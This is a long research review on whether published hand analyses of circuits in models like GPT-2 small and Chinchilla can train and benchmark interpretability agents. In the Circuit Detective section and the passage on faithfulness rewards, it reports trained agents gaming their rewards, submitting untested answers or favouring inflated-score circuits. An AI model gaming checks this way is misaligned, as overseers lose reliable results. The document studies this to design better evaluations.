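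The agent also improved on EAP-IG, the method that chose its 3,000 connections. Khadka compared each of the agent's circuits with one made from the same number of EAP-IG's top-ranked connections. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviors. Between 30% and 50% of its connections were missing from the EAP-IG circuit, and removing those connections lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten.

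The agent is not yet a better tool than the older programs. ACDC, which searches afresh for every behavior, found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviors. On the indirect-object task, it kept 211 connections at a faithfulness of 0.90, while the agent kept 1,123 at 0.96. ACDC needed about 11,900 runs of GPT-2 small for this task, against about 2,500 for the agent. But for the seven new behaviors, the agent's results include extra training on each behavior, which takes another 40,000 runs, more than ACDC used for any behavior. Khadka does not claim that the agent saves computing overall and says the contribution is to show that a model can learn circuit discovery at all.

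An agent can game a faithfulness reward, and the size penalty doesn't prevent this. Geng's group found that the worse of two circuits sometimes scores higher, often because the ablation happens to disrupt it less. An evaluator comparing two circuits meets this error occasionally, but an agent in training tries thousands of circuits and repeats what scored well, so it increasingly favors circuits with inflated scores. Khadka also runs the trained agent sixteen times on each behavior and keeps the best result, which adds to the effect.

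Khadka's defense is a check that the agent never trained on. For six of the seven new behaviors, researchers had already named the components that matter, and the agent's circuits contained most or all of them, from 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement to 7 of 7 for gendered pronouns. The agent can't learn to satisfy this check because it isn't part of the reward. But the pronoun result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the circuit has 390 connections and GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers for them to join. A circuit of that size could include most of the model's important components whatever the agent had learned. Khadka showed that random circuits of equal size are not faithful, but a more relevant comparison would be how many of the named components those random circuits contain.

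The effect a reward measures also determines which components an agent learns to find. In an earlier version of the project, the agent ablated one head at a time, and the reward was the damage to the task minus the damage to ordinary text prediction. On the indirect-object task, three of the agent's four most frequent choices were S-inhibition heads, including its favorite, head 8.10. None of its ten most frequent choices was a name mover. When Khadka ablated all 144 heads one by one, head 9.6, the best-known name mover, ranked 138th, because the backup heads make up for its loss. The agent had correctly learned which single head's removal hurts the model most, but its choices would mislead someone looking for the heads that write the name.

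### Rewarding a published answer

The most direct test of the proposal to train agents on hand analyses is Circuit Detective, a hackathon project that one developer built in under 48 hours and wrote up as *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?* The agent is Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. Its four tools rank attention heads by how strongly they behave like induction heads, ablate a head and report the effect, measure the normal behavior of the model under study, and submit an answer. The five parts of the reward are for making valid tool calls, looking at the ranking, ablating something, submitting a head whose ablation had a measurable effect, and naming the right heads.

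The first task was to find the main induction head in a two-layer toy model, and the answer was always head 1.6. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the untrained model rarely submitted anything, leaving almost nothing to reward. A short round of supervised training on example transcripts raised its success rate to 10.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 79.2%, on 48 attempts. The agent had learned to submit the top entry of a ranked list, which it looked at in every attempt, and it used ablation in only 6.2% of attempts.

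The developer then changed the reward so that full credit required causal evidence, and the agent fell short in two ways. The table gives percentages of attempts.

| Version | Ablated a head | Submitted an answer | Right answer | Right answer backed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 6.2 | 81.2 | 79.2 | not scored |
| Small reward for right answers without ablation | 12.5 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
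| Severe penalty for answers without ablation | 95.8 | 2.1 | not given | 0.0 |
| Final version, with a new task and new messages | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

In the second version, a correct answer without an ablation still earned a small reward, and the agent learned to submit answers without running ablations. A benchmark that graded only answers would have given it a success rate of 83.3%, even though it never tested its answers. In the third version, untested answers were penalized so heavily that the agent ran ablations and then stopped without submitting anything, since it could already collect the reward for ablating. These two failures are the project's most useful result. They show that the need to check process as well as answers, which Bai's group encountered when reviewing finished research, also arises during training, where the agent adapts to whatever the check leaves out.

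The final version uses a different task, in which the developer planted a causal head alongside a decoy. The decoy ranks first, so an agent that trusts the ranking will be wrong. In 251 of 256 attempts, the agent ablated both heads before submitting one, and it almost always chose correctly. It already succeeded 94.9% of the time after 1,536 steps of supervised training on example transcripts. Reinforcement learning added seven successes in 256 attempts, a gain small enough to be chance.

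The agent may also have reached 97.7% by copying the answer rather than choosing between two heads. To stop the agent from quitting early, the developer changed the message it sees after ablating every candidate. The message now lists the submission tool as the required next step, supplies the arguments for the call, and repeats the head in a field called `must_submit`. The write-up shows the placeholder "LxHy" in both the arguments and the field, so readers can't tell what the agent saw there. If the environment fills in the causal head, the agent only has to copy it, but with a neutral placeholder it still has to compare the two ablations and choose.

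The format favors the first reading. A list of arguments for a call the agent "must" make would be odd without a real head in it, and the developer writes that the message gives the agent its last action directly. But the agent submitted the wrong head in five attempts, which is a little surprising if it only had to copy one from the message. The developer could settle this by putting the decoy's name in the field or by leaving the field out during testing.

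A neutral placeholder would not rule out every shortcut either. The causal head appears to have stayed the same throughout, since the developer lists randomized targets as the next milestone. The agent could therefore have learned the head's name during supervised training and run the two ablations only because the reward required them. When the developer randomized the targets in earlier runs, the agent learned to ablate often or to submit often, but never to do both in the right order. The safest conclusion from the final version is that a small language model can learn to carry out a fixed sequence of four steps.

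The developer also trained the agent to find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Its average score, which combines the share of its chosen heads that were correct with the share of correct heads it found, rose from 0 to 0.006 out of 1, and it never solved the task. The agent was a 2-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. A larger one might well do better, but nobody seems to have tried.

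Circuit Detective appears to be the only published project that has used hand analyses directly as a reward. Its final version doesn't count because the answer was planted. In one of the other two attempts, the agent learned to look up a single head in a toy model, and in the other it learned nothing. Khadka kept the published circuits out of the reward, and the decompilers, oracles and program-guessing agents did not use them. The claim that hand analyses can train interpretability agents is therefore almost untested, and the failures so far are better evidence about the reward and the size of the agent than about hand analyses.

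Even a better agent may memorize the known circuit instead of learning to find it. Specifying which 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads belong to the indirect-object circuit takes about 95 bits, roughly the information in a dozen typed characters, and a model with billions of parameters can store that after very little training. Fresh prompts don't help, because the answer stays the same. Renumbering the heads for every attempt would block the simplest form of memorization, but the agent could still recognize the circuit from its behavior. A reward for describing the heads' roles would have the same weakness, since a few sentences cover all seven groups.

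Adding a causal requirement to published labels, as Circuit Detective did, also creates a conflict on this circuit. The developer and Khadka both found that head 8.10 matters most when heads are ablated one at a time. The name movers are among the best-supported groups in the published analysis, but an agent would get almost no reward for finding them if each submitted head had to show a clear effect on its own. To reward that finding, the training setup has to let the agent ablate the backup heads at the same time, as Claude did when it worked out the role of a backup head in Llama-3-8B, and give credit for the combined result.

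## How many verified examples exist, and how far they resemble large models

There is no agreed count of hand analyses good enough to serve as answer keys. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicitly incomplete list of seven circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews more recent work but deliberately does not judge the quality of the studies. Benchmark answer keys add a few more circuits. Any total depends on what counts as an example, so the table states a criterion for each kind.

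| Kind of example | Criterion | Different mechanisms | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks trained on one task | The explanation accounts for nearly all of the network's output on every possible input | 5 | About 200 |
| Circuits in language models trained on text | Researchers published a role for every component or group of components and tested it by intervention | 8, or 13 on a looser count | 7 for the 8 circuits |
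| Planted or compiled mechanisms | The builders know which step each component carries out | 86 in trained networks, many more in compiled ones | 86 trained, about 533,000 compiled |

The five mechanisms in small networks are the clock and the pizza for modular addition, the five-vector method for combining permutations, the single attention head that picks the largest of four numbers, and the method ARC found in its two smallest AlgZoo networks. Most of the 200 networks repeat two of these mechanisms, trained from different random starting points.

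The eight circuits in language models are induction, indirect object, Greater-Than, Docstring, acronyms, colored objects, entity tracking, and three-number addition in Llama-3-8B. The looser count also includes gender bias, subject-verb agreement, two-number arithmetic, multiple-choice answers, and questions about months and weekdays. Each of these five analyses locates components without explaining every one, uses units other than components, or covers only part of the calculation.

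Not all eight are reliable. Tests by Geng and colleagues cast doubt on the Docstring circuit, and tests by Haklay and colleagues cast doubt on most of the value fetchers in the entity-tracking circuit. The induction, indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits have held up best in other groups' tests, so strictly speaking there may be only three verified circuits in language models. The true number is probably higher, since surveys miss papers and few people publish re-tests, but a researcher would have to check each additional circuit before using it.

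The count of planted mechanisms leaves out language models trained to follow a rule, such as the 720 in *Pando*, because their builders know the rule but not how the models carry it out. The 533,000 compiled networks contain far fewer different mechanisms, since many of their programs compute the same function.

### What a score on so few circuits shows

Suppose an agent explains 5 of 6 circuits correctly. Its success rate on the test is 83%, but its true rate on similar circuits could be quite different. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible true rates and works reasonably well for small samples. For a measured rate *p* on *n* independent circuits, its two ends are

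(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Circuits explained | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 44–97% |
| 11 of 13 | 85% | 58–96% |
| 70 of 84 | 83% | 74–90% |

If one agent explains three of six circuits and another explains five, the intervals for their success rates overlap from 44% to 81%. The 13 circuits from the looser count would still leave an interval nearly 40 percentage points wide. The 84 planted circuits that Khan and colleagues used give a much narrower interval, but it applies only to planted circuits.

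Counting each component as a separate case greatly understates the uncertainty in an agent's success rate, because its successes and failures come in groups. The six circuits that Haklay and colleagues used contain 143 components, and an agent that explained 119 of them would get an interval of 76–88% if each one counted separately. But the agent studies all the heads of a circuit on the same kind of prompt, so it will probably misdescribe most of them if it misunderstands the task, and get most of them right if it remembers the paper. In entity tracking, 40 answers depend on one idea about what the value fetchers do.

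A standard formula from survey research shows how much this matters. If a test has *n* components in circuits of average size *m*, and the correlation between results within a circuit is *ρ*, the test is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. Nobody has measured *ρ* for interpretability agents. If it were 0.5, the 143 components would be worth about 12 cases, and if it were 1, they would be worth six.

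The circuits are not fully independent either. Two of the six perform the indirect-object task in different models. Rai and colleagues also cite evidence that the circuits for indirect objects and colored objects share components, such as induction heads, so recognizing those heads in one circuit makes the other easier for an agent to work out.

The interval is also valid only if the tested circuits are a random sample of the mechanisms that people want agents to explain. But researchers chose all eight circuits deliberately, and all eight come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A high score would therefore be informative about large models only if their mechanisms are similar to the tested circuits.

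### The same circuit in larger models

The hope that small models can teach us about large ones rests on the *universality hypothesis*, which Sawant and Krejčí describe as the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They write that without it, attempts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because each model would need a separate analysis. Rai and colleagues review mixed evidence for the hypothesis. Induction heads appear in many models, but in one experiment with GPT-2 models trained from different random starts, only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts across models.

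The most direct test is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks: indirect object, Greater-Than, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, and their developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. An automatic method found the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

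The functions of individual attention heads changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. Later, as the main head for predicting the next item in a series lost that ability, another head gained it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

To find out whether the method also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of Pythia-160M's training. In this circuit, induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass this on, and name movers and copy-suppression heads set the scores of the names. To measure how much each step mattered in other copies and sizes of the model, the researchers disabled the heads identified for that step and divided the damage by the damage from disabling every head that could affect the same destination.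 For example, if disabling all the heads that feed the name movers lowered the logit difference by 2, and disabling only the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.2, the score would be 60%.

Once the circuit had formed, the scores were stable during training. They were mostly above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. This is good evidence that the three steps carry over, because a model using another route would have scored low. However, the larger models also use duplicate token heads, which Pythia-160M doesn't. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia choose the right name, whereas the similar negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against the right choice. Larger models also tend to have larger circuits (correlation 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task).

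An answer key that describes roles may therefore work for several sizes of model, but one that lists heads has to be remade for each. To test agents, a benchmark builder could reuse the indirect-object analysis on dozens of Pythia checkpoints, checking the roles with the same measurements. An agent could not pass by reciting the head numbers from a famous paper, but it could still recite the three steps, and the extra checkpoints would add no new mechanisms to the count.

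All the models in the study share an architecture and training data, which makes similar circuits more likely. The largest model in the circuit analysis had 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers chose tasks that even small models can do. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach an answer, might show less consistency.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) provides the best evidence on whether the methods themselves work in a large model. It studies Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, roughly 36 times as many as GPT-2 small.

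The task was answering multiple-choice questions by letter, which requires a model to work out the right answer and then find its letter. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when graded on the letter, about chance, but 32% when graded on the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%. Finding the letter therefore seems to be a separate skill that only the larger model has. The researchers studied that skill without trying to explain how the model knows the answer.

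The researchers first calculated how much each head and MLP layer directly raises the score of the right letter. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. To check these, they copied all 45 outputs from a run on one question into a run on another. The model then mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. The standard tools therefore located the relevant components, at least for the last stage of the calculation. The researchers also found some of the heads that feed these 45, including one that collects information from the text of the right answer, but they describe that part of the circuit as preliminary.

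Explaining the components was harder. The most interesting heads, which the researchers call *correct letter heads*, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The information that determines where they attend fits into three dimensions, and keeping only those dimensions did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. The researchers guessed that the three dimensions represent position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work with any labels.

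The researchers tested this by changing the questions. Removing the introduction or replacing the line breaks between answers made little difference. When random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. When numbers replaced the letters, the model did poorly and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute. To identify B, the heads apparently use a mixture of its position as the second item and something specific to the letter itself.

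An answer key based on the ordinary questions would have described these heads as finding the *n*th item in a list, and no test on such questions would have exposed the mistake. Smaller models have this problem too, since the indirect-object circuit also does worse on unusual sentences. The analysis of Chinchilla shows that finding important components in a large model is much easier than saying exactly what they respond to, so an agent that does well on localization may still be bad at explanation.

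### Addition in language models

Addition allows the closest comparison between a toy model and real ones. Researchers have worked out the clock method in small networks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that ordinary language models do something very similar. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters.

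These models represent a number as a point on a *generalized helix*, which combines a straight line with several circles:

*a* → [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …] for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The position on the circle with *T* = 10 depends only on the last digit, and the position on the circle with *T* = 2 depends only on whether the number is odd. To add 27 and 35, a model could rotate on each circle separately. Position 7 plus position 5 gives position 2 for *T* = 10, odd plus odd gives even for *T* = 2, and 27 plus 35 gives 62 for *T* = 100. 62 is the only number from 0 to 99 that fits all three results.

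To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal vector for a number with the nearest point on the helix. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size. They then found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the end of the prompt, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

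The researchers could not isolate how the MLP layers combine the two helices. They hypothesize that the layers use the same trigonometric identity as the clock. When they replaced thousands of important neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real neurons. This is fairly strong evidence that the model represents numbers as helices, but weaker evidence that it adds them using the clock method. Zhong and colleagues showed that networks with the same circles can add by either the clock or the pizza method.

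In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favor certain answers. In the subtraction 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a certain pattern in both numbers. No single rule gives 158, but together the rules favor it over the alternatives.

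The circuit for the four arithmetic operations reached a faithfulness of 0.96 when everything outside it was replaced with average values. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. For each operation, the researchers sorted the 3,200 most important neurons into predefined types of rule, and 91% fitted at least one type. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the rule applies to, and by less on other problems. This limited drop would be expected if several rules contribute to each answer.

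These accounts overlap. A neuron that is active when the sum is even follows a wave with a period of 2, so a researcher could equally well call it a heuristic or part of a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. The disagreement is mostly about whether the neurons' combined effect is a single algorithm. Part of the evidence for heuristics in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) is that models do poorly when unfamiliar symbols replace the digits. This is weak evidence against the clock, since a model that stores familiar numbers on circles would not be expected to have learned circles for new symbols.

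Both analyses also have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule themselves and located their circuit using only problems that the models answer correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix of the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they suggest the clock may be one of several methods working together. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes the same point about addition in general, arguing that the usual label suggests one self-contained mechanism, whereas researchers find an "interacting plurality".

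*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that a toy model can suggest the wrong mechanism for a language model. To answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. It adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Addition modulo 12 would have been the natural guess, because language models represent months on a circle and the toy networks that add on circles use the clock.

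The evidence comes from copying internal signals between tasks. When the researchers copied the part of the model's vector that holds the result from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from a question about August into a sum, made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. With signals copied from months questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never named a month. Even when the model had answered the months question wrongly, the copied signal produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

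Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one MLP layer. The neurons fall into groups that each handle one period, such as 2, 5 or 10, and the model uses them for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. These findings support the trigonometric account of those neurons. However, the researchers had to amplify the signals tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

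An agent that had learned from toy networks would recognize the circles and would probably report modular addition. To find the right answer, it would have to test whether the model distinguishes 14 from 2 before it names the month. Toy mechanisms are therefore a good source of hypotheses about large models, but those hypotheses still need testing. The disagreement about heuristics also makes two-number addition poor ground truth for now, except on narrow questions where both accounts agree, such as which layers produce the sum.

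### Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic analyzed a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a method that starts from learned features instead of heads and MLP layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They first build a *replacement model* by swapping the MLP layers for a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to imitate those layers using features that are easier for people to interpret. They then run one prompt and draw an attribution graph of how the features influence each other and the output. They developed the method on simple behaviors of an 18-layer model before Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

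Some of the graphs revealed intermediate steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku never writes down. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. The model also uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages (Willison, 2025).

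Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure based on their own judgment rather than an independent test. They said understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Their published examples come from the successful quarter, and they acknowledge that even those graphs capture only part of the mechanism.

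The method's graphs have two limits as ground truth. First, the replacement model only approximates the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the largest transcoder model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. The graphs include error terms for the difference, but those terms are unexplained. Second, the method holds attention fixed. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads determine which name is copied by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph with fixed attention would show the name being copied but not how the model selected it.

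A graph also describes only one prompt, whereas hand analyses of circuits are meant to explain a behavior across many sentences, so they can be tested on new ones. The graphs therefore belong in the count only as leads for further analysis. They do show recognizable structure in a model that companies use, which is evidence that large models are not hopelessly tangled. But *Pando*'s results suggest caution, because circuit tracing gave its investigator no meaningful help in finding planted rules.

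It isn't clear that researchers have taken component-level analysis much further since then. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues and Khan and colleagues published detailed analyses of Llama models with 8 billion parameters. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) returns to the modular-addition network to study how models generalize across languages, giving each artificial "language" its own symbols for the numbers. It notes that such analyses "would not be possible with real language data and models at scale". Companies may have done more in private, but unpublished analyses can't serve as a public benchmark.

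### Which behaviors researchers study

Even for small models, the circuits people have analyzed are unusual. Rai and colleagues advise researchers to choose a behavior the model performs with high accuracy, because poor performance may mean there is no clear mechanism to find. This is sensible advice for explaining a circuit, but it biases a collection of circuits toward easy cases.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition using only numbers small enough for each model to treat as a single token, and their patching experiments used only sums that the model gets right. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, so those experiments do not cover the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, warn that models that split numbers into digits must use a different or additional method. Lieberum and colleagues used six question topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. Tigges and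 colleagues chose tasks already in the literature that small models can do.

Almost all the circuits in the count perform tasks in which the prompt is short, the answer is a single word or number, and researchers can easily tell which answer is right. Such tasks suit activation patching, but they exclude much of what people want to understand about large models, such as how a model decides to deceive a user, plans a long piece of code, or chooses between two reasonable courses of action. In those cases, no single token marks the behavior, and people would often disagree about the right answer.

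Publication adds a second filter after the analysis. Researchers tend to publish circuits they managed to explain, and failures such as ARC's 432-parameter network rarely appear in the same detail. An agent that practices only on published circuits will never see a problem where the honest answer is that no simple explanation fits. If its reward depends on matching a published explanation, it will learn to give an explanation every time.

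This could badly distort calibration. Suppose that a quarter of behaviors are as tractable as the published ones, and that an agent explains 83% of those but only 30% of the others. Its overall success rate is then 0.25 × 83% + 0.75 × 30%, or about 43%. A benchmark of published circuits would give 83%, and adding more circuits of the same kind would only increase confidence in the wrong number. The quarter comes from Anthropic's experience with its graphs and the 30% is invented, but any large gap in success rate between easy and hard behaviors has the same effect.

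Benchmark builders could reduce this bias by choosing behaviors before anyone knows whether they are tractable. They could draw prompts at random from ordinary text, ask people to analyze each one for a fixed time, and keep the failures in the collection with a note of what remains unexplained. Agents would then earn credit for saying how much of a behavior they had explained. Such a collection would need many more analyses than the thirteen in the looser count, and most of the human time would go into behaviors that nobody manages to explain.

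## What manual analysis costs, and what could replace it

A reliable error rate would take hundreds of verified examples, so the time needed to produce each one matters. Researchers seldom report this time, and the figures they do give measure different things. Reading a single attribution graph takes hours, according to both Anthropic's researchers and *Circuit Oracle*. ARC has spent longer on its networks for finding the second-largest number than on any other family in AlgZoo. It describes its effort on the 432-parameter network as substantial but doesn't quantify it. The clearest figure for a whole circuit is about one day, from an OpenAI project that made circuits easier to analyze by changing how the networks were trained.

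### Networks with most of their weights removed

In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and the model can spread one concept over many of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Having so few connections encourages a network to store each concept in one place. Gradient descent still had to find the mechanisms, whereas in planted models the builders choose them.

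The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else held at its average over the training text. These parts are much finer than whole heads: they are single neurons and single channels, the individual numbers that a head or the residual stream carries. Circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

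The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive for any opening mark, and a "quote type classifier" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's signal to attend to the opening mark and copies the classifier's signal, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

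Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the text gets longer. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 100 average only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

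Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of three circuits, the third of which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. They spent the day deleting parts that the program had wrongly kept, describing the rest, and checking the descriptions by activation patching. The day doesn't include writing the tasks, training the models or isolating the circuits, because they started from circuits that the program had already isolated.

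They chose these three circuits because the circuits looked simple. They are confident in their explanation of the quotation-mark circuit and reasonably confident in that of the bracket circuit, although the latter omits 59 parts with more than 1,200 further connections. They call the variable-tracking circuit only partially interpretable. Leo Gao has since written that such circuits are often simple enough to understand fully with a day's work. The three examples support that claim only for the easiest circuits in models designed to be easy to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) is more cautious, saying that harder behaviors get only partial explanations and that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

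### Finding an explanation and checking it

None of these figures separates the time to find a mechanism from the time to verify it. An automated experiment on single weights does separate the two steps, though in computation rather than human hours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote short Python functions that try to say where the weight matters. The researchers then restored the weight only in the places that a function picked out, and calculated

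recovery = 1 − (*L*ᶠ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

where *L*₀ is the model's normal prediction error, *L*₁ is the error without the weight, and *L*ᶠ is the error with the weight restored only in those places. They repeated the calculation with the weight restored everywhere else, which gives the *inverse*. A function's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the normal error is 2.00 and removing the weight raises it to 2.10. If restoring the weight in the chosen places gives 2.01, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.08, the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A function passes at 0.75, provided it picks out no more than half of the text.

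The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights whose best function passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten more samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight-sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
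| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A short description fits many more weights in sparse models than in dense ones. In Pythia, 12% of the weights seemed to have an explanation, but only about 0.4% passed the strictest test. The researchers picked the best of about 100 candidate functions for each weight, so some candidates probably fitted the original text by luck. Verification was therefore essential in the dense models, where nearly every explanation from the first step was unreliable. Even a function that passes describes only when a weight matters, and somebody still has to work out what the weight does.

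Human explanations have gone through the same process more slowly. The indirect-object analysis appeared in 2022, and other groups were still finding problems with it in 2026. Some checks take little work, like those that cast doubt on the value fetchers. Showing that an explanation leaves nothing out is much harder, and how long it takes depends on the standard it has to meet.

Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older dialogue between researchers, the participants estimated that replacing these heads with code that strictly follows this rule would recover only 10% to 20% of what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. An answer key can therefore correctly label a head as an induction head while explaining only a small part of what the head does.

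### The case for more hand analyses

An obvious objection to learning from weight-sparse models is that nobody uses them in practice. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. The researchers have started to connect sparse and dense models with *bridges*, which translate each layer's internal vectors between a dense model and a sparse model trained to match it. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The two models evidently represent the type of quotation mark in compatible ways, but they might still process it differently.

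Gao and colleagues hope more broadly that the same patterns recur in sparse and dense models of every size, so that researchers could study small models to learn what to look for in large ones. The failure on long lists is modest evidence for this, because an explanation of a sparse model predicted a mistake that dense models also make. But patterns can carry over even when the mechanism does not, as in Llama-3.1-8B's addition of months. Recurring patterns are therefore a good reason to do more analyses as a source of hypotheses, but a weaker reason to assume that the answer from each analysis applies elsewhere.

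Reusing a verified example to test new methods can also justify the effort of producing it. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and tested whether they recovered the known Greater-Than mechanism. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to group the features in a graph, a slow step that people normally do by hand. On questions about state capitals like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate step, the state, in 97 of 100 prompts. *ADAG* (2026), another automatic method for describing graphs, uses the same kind of question on Llama 3.1 8B.

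How often researchers can reuse an example depends on what they are testing. The Greater-Than circuit is as good a test for next year's transcoder as for this year's, because a transcoder can't draw on the published analysis. An agent built on a language model may have been trained on the paper, so researchers can reuse published circuits to test later agents only when the score doesn't depend on what the agent could remember.

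Hand analysis may also teach people to judge agents' reports. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, then had a language model flag the interesting ones for human reviewers, who need to recognize a bad explanation. Khan and colleagues found that even people have difficulty judging experiments. Tracing a few circuits by hand would plausibly help, but nobody seems to have measured this. If it does help, repeating an old analysis would probably train people about as well as doing a new one.

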